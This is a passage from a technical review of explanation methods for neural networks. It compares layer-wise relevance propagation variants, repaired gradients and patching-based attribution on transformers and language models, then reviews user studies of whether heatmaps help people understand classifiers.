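The source of the advantage differs between the two networks. On the image transformer, changing CP-LRP's rule for the linear layers from LRP-ε to LRP-γ, which favours positive contributions, raises its score from 2.53 to 6.06. Letting relevance through the softmax then adds only 0.13. Most of the gain therefore comes from favouring positive contributions, as it does on convolutional networks. Achtibat and colleagues call adjusting γ crucial for image transformers.

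The AttnLRP experiments on LLaMa didn't use LRP-γ because there was no visible noise, so AttnLRP's lead there must come from how it treats normalization, gates and attention. This fits poorly with the shattering argument that gradients should get noisier with depth, because ViT-B-16 needed smoothing with only 12 layers, while LLaMa 2-7b didn't with 32.

A second experiment suggests that the number of products matters more than depth. Achtibat and colleagues measured how often the top-ranked token lay inside the correct answer to a reading question. On Flan-T5-XL, which uses standard attention, AttnLRP scored 94% and CP-LRP 91%. On Mixtral 8x7b, which adds gated layers and a softmax that routes tokens to different sub-networks, AttnLRP scored 96% and CP-LRP 50%. The test assumes that the model relies only on the words in the answer, so it measures plausibility as much as faithfulness. But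 that assumption applies to both methods, so it alone can't easily explain a 46-point gap.

### Later removal tests of LRP

LRP needs a separate implementation for each new architecture. Lee and Millan Arias (2025) address this problem in *Always Keep Your Promises*. Their method, DynamicLRP, defines rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, and follows the record of operations that software keeps for computing gradients. This record lacks some of the values LRP needs. For example, the software doesn't store the terms of a sum, because the sum's derivative doesn't depend on them. DynamicLRP postpones the relevance calculation that needs the missing terms, continues through the network until it can reconstruct them, and then completes the calculation. It covered 99.92% of the operations in 15 architectures.

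Lee and Millan Arias ran a removal test on ViT-B-16 that blurred four patches at a time. DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.10 and Gradient×Input −0.003, about the same as a random order. On the convolutional VGG16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77, an existing LRP implementation 1.69 and SmoothGrad 1.50. Gradient methods trailed LRP by far more on the transformer than on VGG16, although SmoothGrad wasn't tested on the transformer.

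LRP was also slower in their timings than its reputation for speed suggests. On the transformer, Gradient×Input processed 59.9 images per second, DynamicLRP 9.7 and AttnLRP 6.0. All three need one backward pass, but LRP's pass requires more computation.

Bakish and colleagues compared positional LRP only with AttnLRP, so their results don't show whether positional LRP beats a gradient method. Its gains over AttnLRP are mostly small. On LLaMa 2-7B, the area under the activation curve rose from 0.779 with AttnLRP to 0.796 with positional LRP. On LLaMa 3-8B, it rose from 0.365 to 0.377 for multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 for next-word prediction. On the image transformer DeiT, positional LRP did better than AttnLRP at all three model sizes when the least relevant patches were removed first, but worse on the smallest model when the most relevant were removed first.

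It isn't clear that position explains these gains. When Bakish and colleagues stopped collecting positive relevance separately at each layer, the LLaMa 2-7B score fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's. So at least part of the improvement depends on how the method adds up scores across layers. Ranking tokens by positional relevance alone gave 0.771, almost as good as AttnLRP. Positional relevance may carry information about which tokens the model attends to, since rotated queries and keys determine the attention weights. Or the test may not distinguish well between decent rankings.

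*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, which studies networks trained on gene activity, does include gradient baselines. Two of its three networks are language models that read a cell as a list of gene names sorted by activity. The third, scGPT, reads each gene's name and its activity. The removal test masked genes in both orders and tracked the score for the predicted cell type.

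| Method | Pythia-410M | Gemma2-2B | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, frozen attention weights | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| LRP, AttnLRP rules | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient×Input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Random | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

Both versions of LRP in the table beat both gradient methods on every network, so LRP ranks first whichever version is used. Choosing the better version does inflate its lead over Integrated Gradients on Pythia-410M, from 0.038 to 0.123. The researchers also used this same test to choose the final combination of rules for each network, which favours LRP.

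The negative scores are informative too. The measure subtracts the result of one removal order from that of the other, so reversing a ranking flips the sign of its score. The reversed Gradient×Input ranking for Pythia-410M would therefore score 0.600, far above the roughly zero expected from pure noise. This means the Gradient×Input attributions contain information about importance, but much of it has the wrong sign. That would fit a problem at normalization, where Mehri and colleagues trace misleading negative attributions to the derivative of the denominator.

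The same study includes one check without a removal curve. In a network that predicts how cells respond when one gene is altered, the researchers removed the input that identifies the altered gene and measured how much each output changed. The relevance LRP assigned to this input had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the changes, in absolute value. Replacing the AttnLRP rules with frozen attention weights in the upper part of the network hardly changed the gene rankings. The researchers did not include any gradient methods in this check.

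### Repaired gradients

Supporters of gradient methods have responded by changing the backward pass too. Mehri and colleagues' LibraGrad freezes normalization denominators, attention weights and the gates of GELU and SiLU, and halves the gradient at SwiGLU products. Any gradient-based method can then use the corrected gradient. They tested this on ViT-B with 1,000 images from each of four datasets, removing the most influential parts of each image first. Higher scores mean the predictions failed sooner.

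| Method | Ordinary gradient | Repaired gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 37.0 | 38.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 36.6 | – |
| Grad-CAM summed over layers | 44.5 | 56.8 |
| FullGrad+ | 48.1 | 62.8 |

For comparison, a random order scored 26.9, AliLRP 33.9 and AttnLRP 40.6. FullGrad+ adds up Gradient×Input maps from every layer and includes bias contributions. Even with ordinary gradients, it beat both versions of LRP.

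The gradient method does win here, but repairing the gradient is only part of the reason. The repair added just 1.1 points to Gradient×Input, and on the X-ray collection it lowered the score from 25.5 to 21.6. Summing over layers makes a much bigger difference, but the LRP baselines were not summed this way. They might benefit too, since Positional LRP gained from collecting scores layer by layer. The setting of γ also matters, since it greatly changed Achtibat and colleagues' results on the same kind of network. AttnLRP without LRP-γ would be a much weaker baseline.

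Edin and colleagues provide the best comparison on language models. Their method, GIM, combines frozen normalization and halved products with a new treatment of the softmax. When two tokens carry the same information and share the attention equally, lowering the score of either one hardly changes the output, because the softmax shifts its weight to the other. The derivative for each score is then close to zero, although lowering both would change the output a lot. GIM approximates this joint effect by halving the attention scores before recomputing the softmax for the backward pass, which spreads the weights more evenly.

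They tested it on seven models of 1 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families, with six datasets for tasks such as fact checking and detecting hate speech. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls without the top-ranked tokens, so higher is better. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when only those tokens remain, so lower is better. AttnLRP had no implementation for Gemma. Averaged over the 30 pairs of model and dataset on which every method ran, the results are:

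| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| AttnLRP | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| GIM | 0.69 | 0.36 |

AttnLRP and GIM are far ahead of the rest and almost level with each other. Edin and colleagues chose GIM's softmax setting using two of the six datasets, so its small lead in sufficiency may not mean much. The average for Integrated Gradients somewhat understates its performance. It scored close to zero on one Qwen model for five of the six datasets, which looks like the result of a bad baseline or a numerical problem. On the smaller Gemma model, it beat GIM in comprehensiveness on three datasets.

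Edin and colleagues also removed GIM's alterations one at a time on five of the models. These are the averages over 30 pairs:

| Version | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Ordinary softmax gradient | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Normalization not frozen | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Products not halved | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from freezing normalization and halving products, which AttnLRP also does. This explains why the two methods do equally well. It also identifies the errors of ordinary Gradient×Input on language models more directly than any comparison of named methods could.

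None of these language-model comparisons scores tokens by the length of their gradient vectors, a method that easily beat Gradient×Input in the planted-word test on BERT. This method doesn't multiply the gradient by the input, so the cancellation at normalization doesn't affect it in the same way. The largest model tested also has only 9 billion parameters, which is small for a language model in 2026.

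### Is a gradient with frozen terms still a gradient method?

Researchers disagree about whether AttnLRP is a gradient-based method. Edin and colleagues classify it as one, while Mehri and colleagues treat it as a rival to such methods. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which uses AttnLRP to study what a forecasting model depends on, expresses AttnLRP as the input times a gradient with altered local derivatives.

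The algebra supports that description. Under LRP-ε with a negligible ε, a linear layer passes relevance back exactly as the chain rule would. Passing relevance unchanged through GELU is the same as freezing its gate. So if someone applies the rules of Ali and colleagues throughout an image transformer and treats GELU this way, the result is identical to Gradient×Input with LibraGrad's repairs. One is a propagation method by name and the other a gradient method, and they return the same numbers. (The 38.1 and 33.9 in the LibraGrad test probably differ because the AliLRP implementation handled GELU differently.)

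LibraGrad and GIM count as propagation methods if a gradient method has to use the ordinary derivative of the network's output. But a frozen gradient can also be described as the ordinary gradient of a different network. Holding an image transformer's attention weights, gates and denominators constant makes it linear in the input, apart from constant terms. Since the main attribution methods agree on linear models, the repaired scores are exactly right for a network in which those values stay the same for every input.

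In the real network, attention weights depend on the input. In a question about the colour of a cat, the word "cat" may matter mostly because it directs attention to the right part of the text. Methods that freeze the attention weights give the word no credit for this, while AttnLRP and GIM give it some. The better choice depends on whether the user wants to know only where the information came from or also what directed attention there. Edin and colleagues make a similar point about GIM, whose softmax gradient suits a change that affects several attention scores at once but may mislead if only one changes.

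The claim that LRP outperforms ordinary Gradient×Input on transformers is well supported. There is no clear winner between LRP and repaired gradients, and in some cases they are the same method. LRP's advantage on language models also isn't evidence for the rules that did well on convolutional networks, because those rules won by favouring positive contributions and AttnLRP did well on LLaMa without favouring them.

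## Interventions inside language models

Deleting words from the input shows which words affected a language model's output, but not which parts of the model contributed to it. Researchers who study a model's internal computations need attribution scores for its attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer), neurons and whole layers. They can check these scores by replacing a single activation inside the model and measuring how the output changes.

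### Three formulas

Most of these studies use a task called indirect object identification. The model reads "After Ann and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to" and should continue with "Ann". A second prompt swaps the roles of the two people, so the right answer becomes "Tom". The metric $L$ is the model's score for "Ann" minus its score for "Tom".

Activation patching runs the model on the original prompt $x$, overwrites the activation $a_n$ of one component with its value from the second prompt $x'$, and lets the rest of the model continue as usual. The effect of component $n$ is the change in the metric:

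$$c(n)=L\big(x \mid a_n\leftarrow a_n(x')\big)-L(x)$$

This is a measurement, but it takes one forward pass per component. That is practical for the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, but it takes a great deal of compute for the model's 458,752 MLP neurons (the ordinary neurons in the blocks between attention layers), each of which has a separate activation at every token.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each activation's change by the gradient:

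$$\hat c_{\text{AtP}}(n)=\big(a_n(x')-a_n(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_n}(x)$$

It needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, kept this structure and cost but replaced the gradient with a coefficient from LRP:

$$\hat c_{\text{RelP}}(n)=\big(a_n(x')-a_n(x)\big)\cdot\rho_n(x)$$

Here $\rho_n$ is the relevance per unit of activation, so $a_n\rho_n$ would be the component's ordinary relevance. All three quantities are averages over many prompt pairs. The method is called relevance patching, or RelP.

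The normalization example from the previous section shows where the estimates differ. The output is $y=x_1/\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}$, which is 0.6 for the vector (3, 4). RelP treats the vector's length as fixed at 5.

| New vector | Activation patching | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 4) | −1.2 | −0.77 | −1.2 |
| (4, 3) | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.2 |
| (3, 0) | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0 |

RelP is exact in the first two rows because the new vector also has length 5. In the last row, the patch works only by changing the length, and RelP misses the effect completely. So RelP should do well when the two prompts are similar, such as a pair with swapped names, and worse when a patch shrinks or enlarges the activations a lot.

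### How closely RelP tracks activation patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on 100 prompt pairs and eight models. They patched the outputs of attention layers and MLP blocks, as well as the residual stream, the running sum that the skip connections carry through the model. The table gives each estimate's correlation with activation patching, with attribution patching listed first.

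| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 → 0.993 | 0.961 → 0.982 | 0.671 → 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 → 0.967 | 0.981 → 0.986 | 0.728 → 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
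| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.684 → 0.922 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |

RelP wins 23 of the 24 comparisons, losing only on attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. Its gains are large for the residual stream and the MLP outputs, but small for attention outputs in most models.

The most striking pair of correlations, 0.006 against 0.956 on the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, probably exaggerates how inaccurate attribution patching is. A few extreme errors can bring a correlation close to zero, and the maps for GPT-2 Large show that attribution patching is especially inaccurate at the first MLP block. That block works almost like a second embedding of the words, and linear estimates are known to be unstable there. The estimates for the remaining layers may well have been usable.

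These results don't support the idea that LRP's advantage comes from gradients shattering with depth. On MLP outputs, attribution patching scores 0.195, 0.551 and 0.006 as GPT-2 gets deeper, with no consistent trend. RelP does worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest model and the only one in this experiment above 2 billion parameters. Its lead there is still clear, but a correlation of 0.55 to 0.62 is a weak basis for deciding which components matter.

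In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, RelP differed from the ordinary gradient only in that it treated the normalization denominators and the GELU gates as constants. It used LRP-0 for the linear layers, which is the same as the ordinary gradient, and left attention unchanged. RelP's advantage on these models therefore shows that a corrected gradient outperforms the ordinary one, as the removal tests on language models also found.

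Later papers use the name RelP for somewhat different procedures. The version in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) takes the gradient on the altered prompt instead of the original. Others also freeze the attention weights. A result for "RelP", like a result for "LRP", therefore applies only to the set of rules used to obtain it.

### Against Integrated Gradients

Attribution patching is a weak baseline because it uses the gradient at a single point. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that it underestimates an effect whenever the metric is flat at that point. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by averaging gradients along the line between the two prompts.

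To compare RelP with this stronger method, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for circuits, small sets of components that are enough to produce a behaviour. They keep a circuit $C$ running and set every other component to its average activation. With $L(\varnothing)$ for the metric when all components are averaged and $L(M)$ for the full model, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{L(C)-L(\varnothing)}{L(M)-L(\varnothing)}$$

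The task was to make a verb agree with its subject ("the athlete that the managers like" rather than "likes"). The model was Pythia-70M, and the components were features from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of more interpretable features. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from Integrated Gradients with 10 steps and took a fraction of the computation. They were somewhat better when built from plain neurons.

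In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, a model more than a hundred times larger. They chose circuits using 300 sentence pairs and tested them on 40 new ones. RelP did better than Integrated Gradients in almost every setting, with one backward pass instead of ten. The exception was sparse autoencoder features of the residual stream, where RelP brought no improvement. A circuit of about 200 MLP neurons was nearly perfect.

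This is better evidence for RelP than the correlations. The competing method is stronger, the model is larger, and the researchers tested the circuits using the original model's ordinary forward pass, so the test doesn't rely on RelP's simplifications. However, the task is very simple, and Integrated Gradients might have done better with more steps.

For some purposes the choice of method makes little difference. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), RelP and Integrated Gradients agreed on 44 of the top 50 neurons in Pythia-1B, and both ranked all 18 neurons of the final circuit in their top 35. RelP's high ranking of the circuit neurons is partly a result of the selection process, because the researchers had used RelP, not Integrated Gradients, to pick the candidates.

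### A second-order correction to the gradient

RelP replaces the gradient, but one can also keep the gradient and correct its error. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, started from Taylor's theorem. If patching changes an activation by $\delta$, the error of attribution patching is

$$c-\hat c_{\text{AtP}}=\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\Phi(\delta)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation, and $\Phi$ is a remainder that grows with the cube of $\delta$. The first term measures how much the slope changes along the way.

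Zhang and Wang found that this curvature comes almost entirely from the layers above the patched neuron, rather than from the neuron itself, such as the bend in its GELU. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's own, and the two were practically uncorrelated. Correcting with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

The right correction needs only the product $H\delta$, which one extra backward pass can compute without computing $H$ itself. But if the patch is large, a single correction can overshoot. In the first row of the normalization example, it moves the estimate from −0.77 to −1.60, when the true effect is −1.2. Splitting the patch into $K$ smaller steps and correcting each one shrinks the bound on the remaining error in proportion to $1/K^2$. With five steps, the estimate in the example is −1.22.

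Zhang and Wang scored methods on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, giving the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 | 54.71 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 | 34.07 |
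| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 | 77.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – | 30.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | – | 71.35 |

On the name task, the five-step correction removes most of the error in GPT-2 and Llama. One GPT-2 head, known to detect repeated names, ranks 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates that effect by a factor of 4.4. Even a single correction raises the head to 12th.

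The rows for factual questions are much less encouraging, and they are puzzling. Zhang and Wang applied Integrated Gradients to one head at a time. Because the integral of a slope along a path is exactly the change between its endpoints, the error should go to zero with enough steps, yet it was still 41% after ten steps on Gemma. On Pythia's name task, the error was slightly higher with 35 steps (18.47%) than with ten. Something other than too few steps must account for a good part of the error, so the similar values in the last few columns don't prove that either method has reached the limit of what is possible.

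Integrated Gradients is impractical in this form because it would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt on Llama, while activation patching would give the exact effect of patching each head in 1,024 forward passes. The second-order correction can treat all components together and took 2.2 seconds per prompt on Pythia-410M, compared with 0.8 for attribution patching. However, this batched version multiplies $H$ by the changes in all heads at once, which adds interactions between heads that aren't part of the effect of patching a single head.

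The correction also provides a warning signal, since a second-order term that is large relative to the first-order estimate suggests that the estimate may be unreliable. This is useful because the accuracy of attribution patching is hard to predict. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that attribution patching correlated with activation patching at 0.946 in one model. In another model, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect for a type of change whose measured effect was negative.

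Zhang and Wang left RelP out of their comparison because it works at a different granularity, so their results don't show whether RelP or the second-order correction is better. The RelP correlations don't show this either, because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the estimates. If every estimated effect were half its true size, the correlation would be perfect but the relative error would be large.

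The two papers show a similar pattern of failure. Zhang and Wang's median error for attribution patching in Pythia-410M was 4% for attention heads but 45% for the residual stream, which the correction reduced to 14%. RelP's gains were also small for attention and large for the residual stream. For attention in GPT-2 Small, where RelP was slightly worse than attribution patching, the correction is probably the better choice. For MLP outputs, the evidence doesn't favour either.

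### Why GIM finds better circuits and worse heads

GIM, the repaired gradient that tied with AttnLRP in the removal tests, has the largest error in four of the five rows of that table. Across all the models and tasks, it did significantly worse than attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons. Yet Edin and colleagues report that GIM comfortably beats the established methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a standard test of circuit-finding methods.

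MIB scores the connections between a model's components. GPT-2 has 32,491 of these connections. MIB keeps the top-ranked ones, patches all the others with activations from a second prompt, and measures faithfulness for circuits ranging from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. The main score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. It can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out harmful connections can outperform the full model.

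| Model and task | Attribution patching | Activation patching | Integrated Gradients | Five-step correction | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 1.20 | 2.30 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | 0.26 | 1.21 | 1.63 | 1.76 | 2.02 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.33 | 2.47 |
| Gemma-2 2B, names | 1.29 | – | 3.20 | 2.15 | 3.54 |
| Gemma-2 2B, multiple choice | 1.49 | – | 1.64 | 1.97 | 2.52 |

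The five-step column comes from Zhang and Wang, and the rest from Edin and colleagues. The two papers' scores for attribution patching agree to within about 0.02 on these rows. A random ranking scores about 0.27. Averaged over all 11 settings, GIM scored 2.13, Integrated Gradients 1.56 and attribution patching 0.93.

A test that removes one token at a time can miss tokens that matter, because other tokens with the same information can compensate for the loss in the softmax. Edin and colleagues explain this with an analogy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same time. The prisoner dies even if either soldier is held back, so testing one soldier at a time would suggest that neither caused the death. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined.

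A per-head test ablates one attention head at a time. If two heads are redundant, so that either one is enough to produce the behaviour, ablating one has an effect close to zero. GIM gets this effect wrong because it is designed to estimate the joint effect of ablating both. A circuit test instead ablates everything outside the circuit. GIM's ranking keeps both heads in the circuit, whereas a ranking that gave both a score of zero would leave them out and the behaviour would disappear.

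GIM's halving rule probably adds to its per-head errors. In the previous section's example, where an input of 3 gave a product of 180, halving the gradient is exactly right if the patch sets the input to 0. If the patch lowers the input only to 2.9, the output falls by 11.8, while the ordinary gradient predicts 12 and the halved gradient predicts 6. GIM also halves the gradient where attention weights multiply values, even if only the values change. The attribution for an early head can therefore be far too small if the head's influence passes through several later attention layers. Circuit scores depend only on the order and sign of the attributions, so much of this error does not affect them.

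*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out weaknesses in MIB's main score. Half of the area comes from circuits that contain at least half of the connections, so small circuits, the ones people can hope to understand, have little effect on the score. Very high faithfulness at one size can also hide poor faithfulness at another. On a second MIB score, which measures how far the circuit's faithfulness is from 1 and ignores the signs of attributions, GIM was about as good as Integrated Gradients. Much of GIM's lead on the main score may therefore come from telling helpful connections from harmful ones.

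Arora, Wu and colleagues report that RelP, which is based on LRP, was the best attribution method in their own MIB tests. By September 2026, a method from Arora, Acharya and colleagues had overtaken both RelP and GIM, scoring 5.6 on the official leaderboard against 1.95 for the runner-up. It learns its ranking of components by gradient descent, switching off random numbers of them during training. Its rankings resembled those of AttnLRP, but also those of a version of Integrated Gradients that samples random points on the path. The weaker gradient methods disagreed with it about MLP blocks but hardly at all about attention heads, as RelP's results would suggest.

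### How far activation patching deserves to be the reference

Attribution patching was invented to approximate activation patching, so it is natural to judge it by how closely the two agree. Activation patching is less obviously the right standard for judging whether an attribution has found the components that matter. On the multiple-choice task in the table, circuits chosen by exact activation patching scored 0.85, which is no better than circuits chosen by its crude gradient estimate and about a third of GIM's score.

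The effect measured by activation patching can depend on the direction of the patch. Suppose the output is the larger of two activations, which are both 1 on the original prompt and both 0 on a second prompt. Patching either activation from the second run into the original run changes nothing, because the other activation is still 1. Patching either one from the original run into the second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each activation therefore has an effect of 0 in one direction and 1 in the other, and papers in this literature use both directions.

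Redundancy of this kind is common in language models. Besides the softmax, its known sources include backup heads that take over when another head fails, and MLP neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output. Normalization also contributes, because removing one component shrinks the vector and normalization then amplifies the rest. Activation patching includes this amplification, while RelP is designed to ignore it. When the two disagree for that reason, RelP has failed to approximate patching, but it may still better reflect what the component contributed in the unpatched run.

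A patched run is also artificial. One component behaves as if Tom had given the ball while everything computed alongside it reflects Ann's version, and no real sentence may ever produce that combination. Taking the replacement from a closely matched prompt keeps the activation itself realistic, unlike setting it to zero, but can't make the combination realistic. The response of the layers above may then be weak evidence of how they normally work, as with an image classifier given a photograph that is half grey.

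Patching several components together would reveal redundancy, but $n$ components have $2^n$ possible subsets. Circuit tests sample only a few of these, selected using the ranking being tested.

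## What people can learn from heatmaps

Interventions can show whether an attribution is right about a network, but not what people learn from it. The edge-detector comparison showed that a picture can look like a good explanation without depending on the network at all. A common criticism of LRP is that its heatmaps might likewise persuade people without teaching them anything true. Researchers can measure how often this happens by comparing how well people do a task with and without heatmaps.

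### Approval, performance and faithfulness

People's approval of an explanation is poor evidence that it is faithful to the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to assess an explanation's faithfulness wouldn't need the explanation. People can instead assess its plausibility. To illustrate the danger, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation.

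Jacovi and Goldberg also reject evidence based on how well people perform a task with an explanation's help. A system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights and reject the others. If the model is right 70% of the time, so is someone who accepts every prediction, while someone who follows the highlights could reach 100%. Yet the highlights are random and reveal nothing about how the model works.

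User studies are still worthwhile, because an explanation that nobody can use has failed even if it is faithful. A complete list of a network's weights is a perfectly faithful account of it, as Colin, Fel and colleagues point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), but nobody could use it. Samek and colleagues accept in principle that the value of an explanation is how much better people do at their task with it than without it, though they consider this hard to test. Faithfulness and usefulness therefore need separate tests.

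### Checking a classifier's answers

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to decide whether a ResNet-34 had labelled a photograph correctly. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, and others saw the three most similar training photographs with that label. A control group saw a heatmap from a separate network that finds the most eye-catching object, regardless of the classifier. A third of the labels were correct, and a third of the photographs contained an adversarial perturbation.

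| Shown besides label and confidence | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Control heatmap | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, neither attribution method did significantly better than the control heatmap. The similar photographs beat Grad-CAM by 3.5 points, about half a standard deviation. On dog breeds, which most participants didn't know well, Extremal Perturbation lowered accuracy by 5 points, again about half a standard deviation. How well a heatmap covered the object correlated only weakly with accuracy (−0.12 to 0.22).

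Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, weighting the results by how often the network succeeds and fails in practice. People who saw only the network's confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and each of the three heatmaps, including the control, raised that by roughly 2 to 4 points. The control heatmap improved people's decisions about the classifier despite having nothing to do with it, which is close to the case that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined.

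The study didn't test LRP. It also left out the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, because in a pilot their heatmaps seemed too noisy to be useful.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 participants each. Of the four explanation methods tested, only Grad-CAM explains an existing network; the other three are built into networks designed to be interpretable. The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. When shown Grad-CAM heatmaps for photographs of birds, participants believed 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones.

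Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust predictions even when the predictions are wrong. They may be right, but the study had no comparison group that made the same judgements without explanations, and people who tend to say yes would produce similar results.

In a harder task, participants saw Grad-CAM heatmaps for four bird species and had to pick the correct one. They succeeded 71% of the time when the network was right and 26% of the time when it was wrong, barely better than guessing. A heatmap explains the network's score, so it can't be expected to reveal the correct species when the network is wrong. On the fairer question of which species the network had chosen, participants were correct 69% of the time when the network was right and 54% when it was wrong, so they learned something about the network from the heatmaps.

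### Predicting what a classifier will do

Colin and colleagues measured this kind of learning more directly. Their 1,150 participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and heatmaps, then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps, and repeated this twice. The trick of highlighting random words and punctuation marks would fail in this test, because participants couldn't learn from those highlights how the classifier will treat a new image.

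Each of the three tasks used a different classifier. The first told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second sorted leaves from two plant families, which the researchers chose because leaf shape alone doesn't distinguish them. The third, a ResNet-50, often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The scores below are participants' accuracy over the three rounds, divided by the accuracy of people who never saw a heatmap. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain.

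| Method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient×Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control heatmap that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Heatmaps can help people learn to predict a classifier's answers. By the last round of the husky task, people who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted 84% of the answers correctly, compared with 63% for people who had trained without heatmaps. The control heatmap didn't help, so extra attention to the images can't explain the gain.

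The best method depended on the task. The plain gradient was among the worst for huskies and tied for the best for leaves, perhaps because leaf veins and edges are fine details, whereas snow fills much of a picture. Nguyen and colleagues had dropped this method because of how its heatmaps looked. No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which parts of an image the network used but not which features it detected there, which is little help when both animals have similar ears and snouts.

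They also found that scores on the deletion test, a standard removal test, predicted usefulness poorly, and that better scores may even go with less useful heatmaps. They call this alarming, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. It comes from six methods and three tasks, and the values used to fill in the removed parts of the input can change which method scores best. Deletion scores may have failed to predict usefulness because they measure faithfulness unreliably.

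### Looking for a shortcut

People often use heatmaps to look for shortcuts, which are features that accompany the right answer in the training data but have no real connection with it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts (a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only one of the two groups knew about the possible shortcuts.

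People who hadn't been warned gave a classifier that relied on a shortcut a median rating of 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 with no explanation. SmoothGrad seems to have made them more hesitant, but it didn't lead them to reject the classifier. People who had been warned also gave a median rating of 3 with SmoothGrad. The median was 2 only among warned users of TCAV, which tests a network's sensitivity to a concept the user names in advance.

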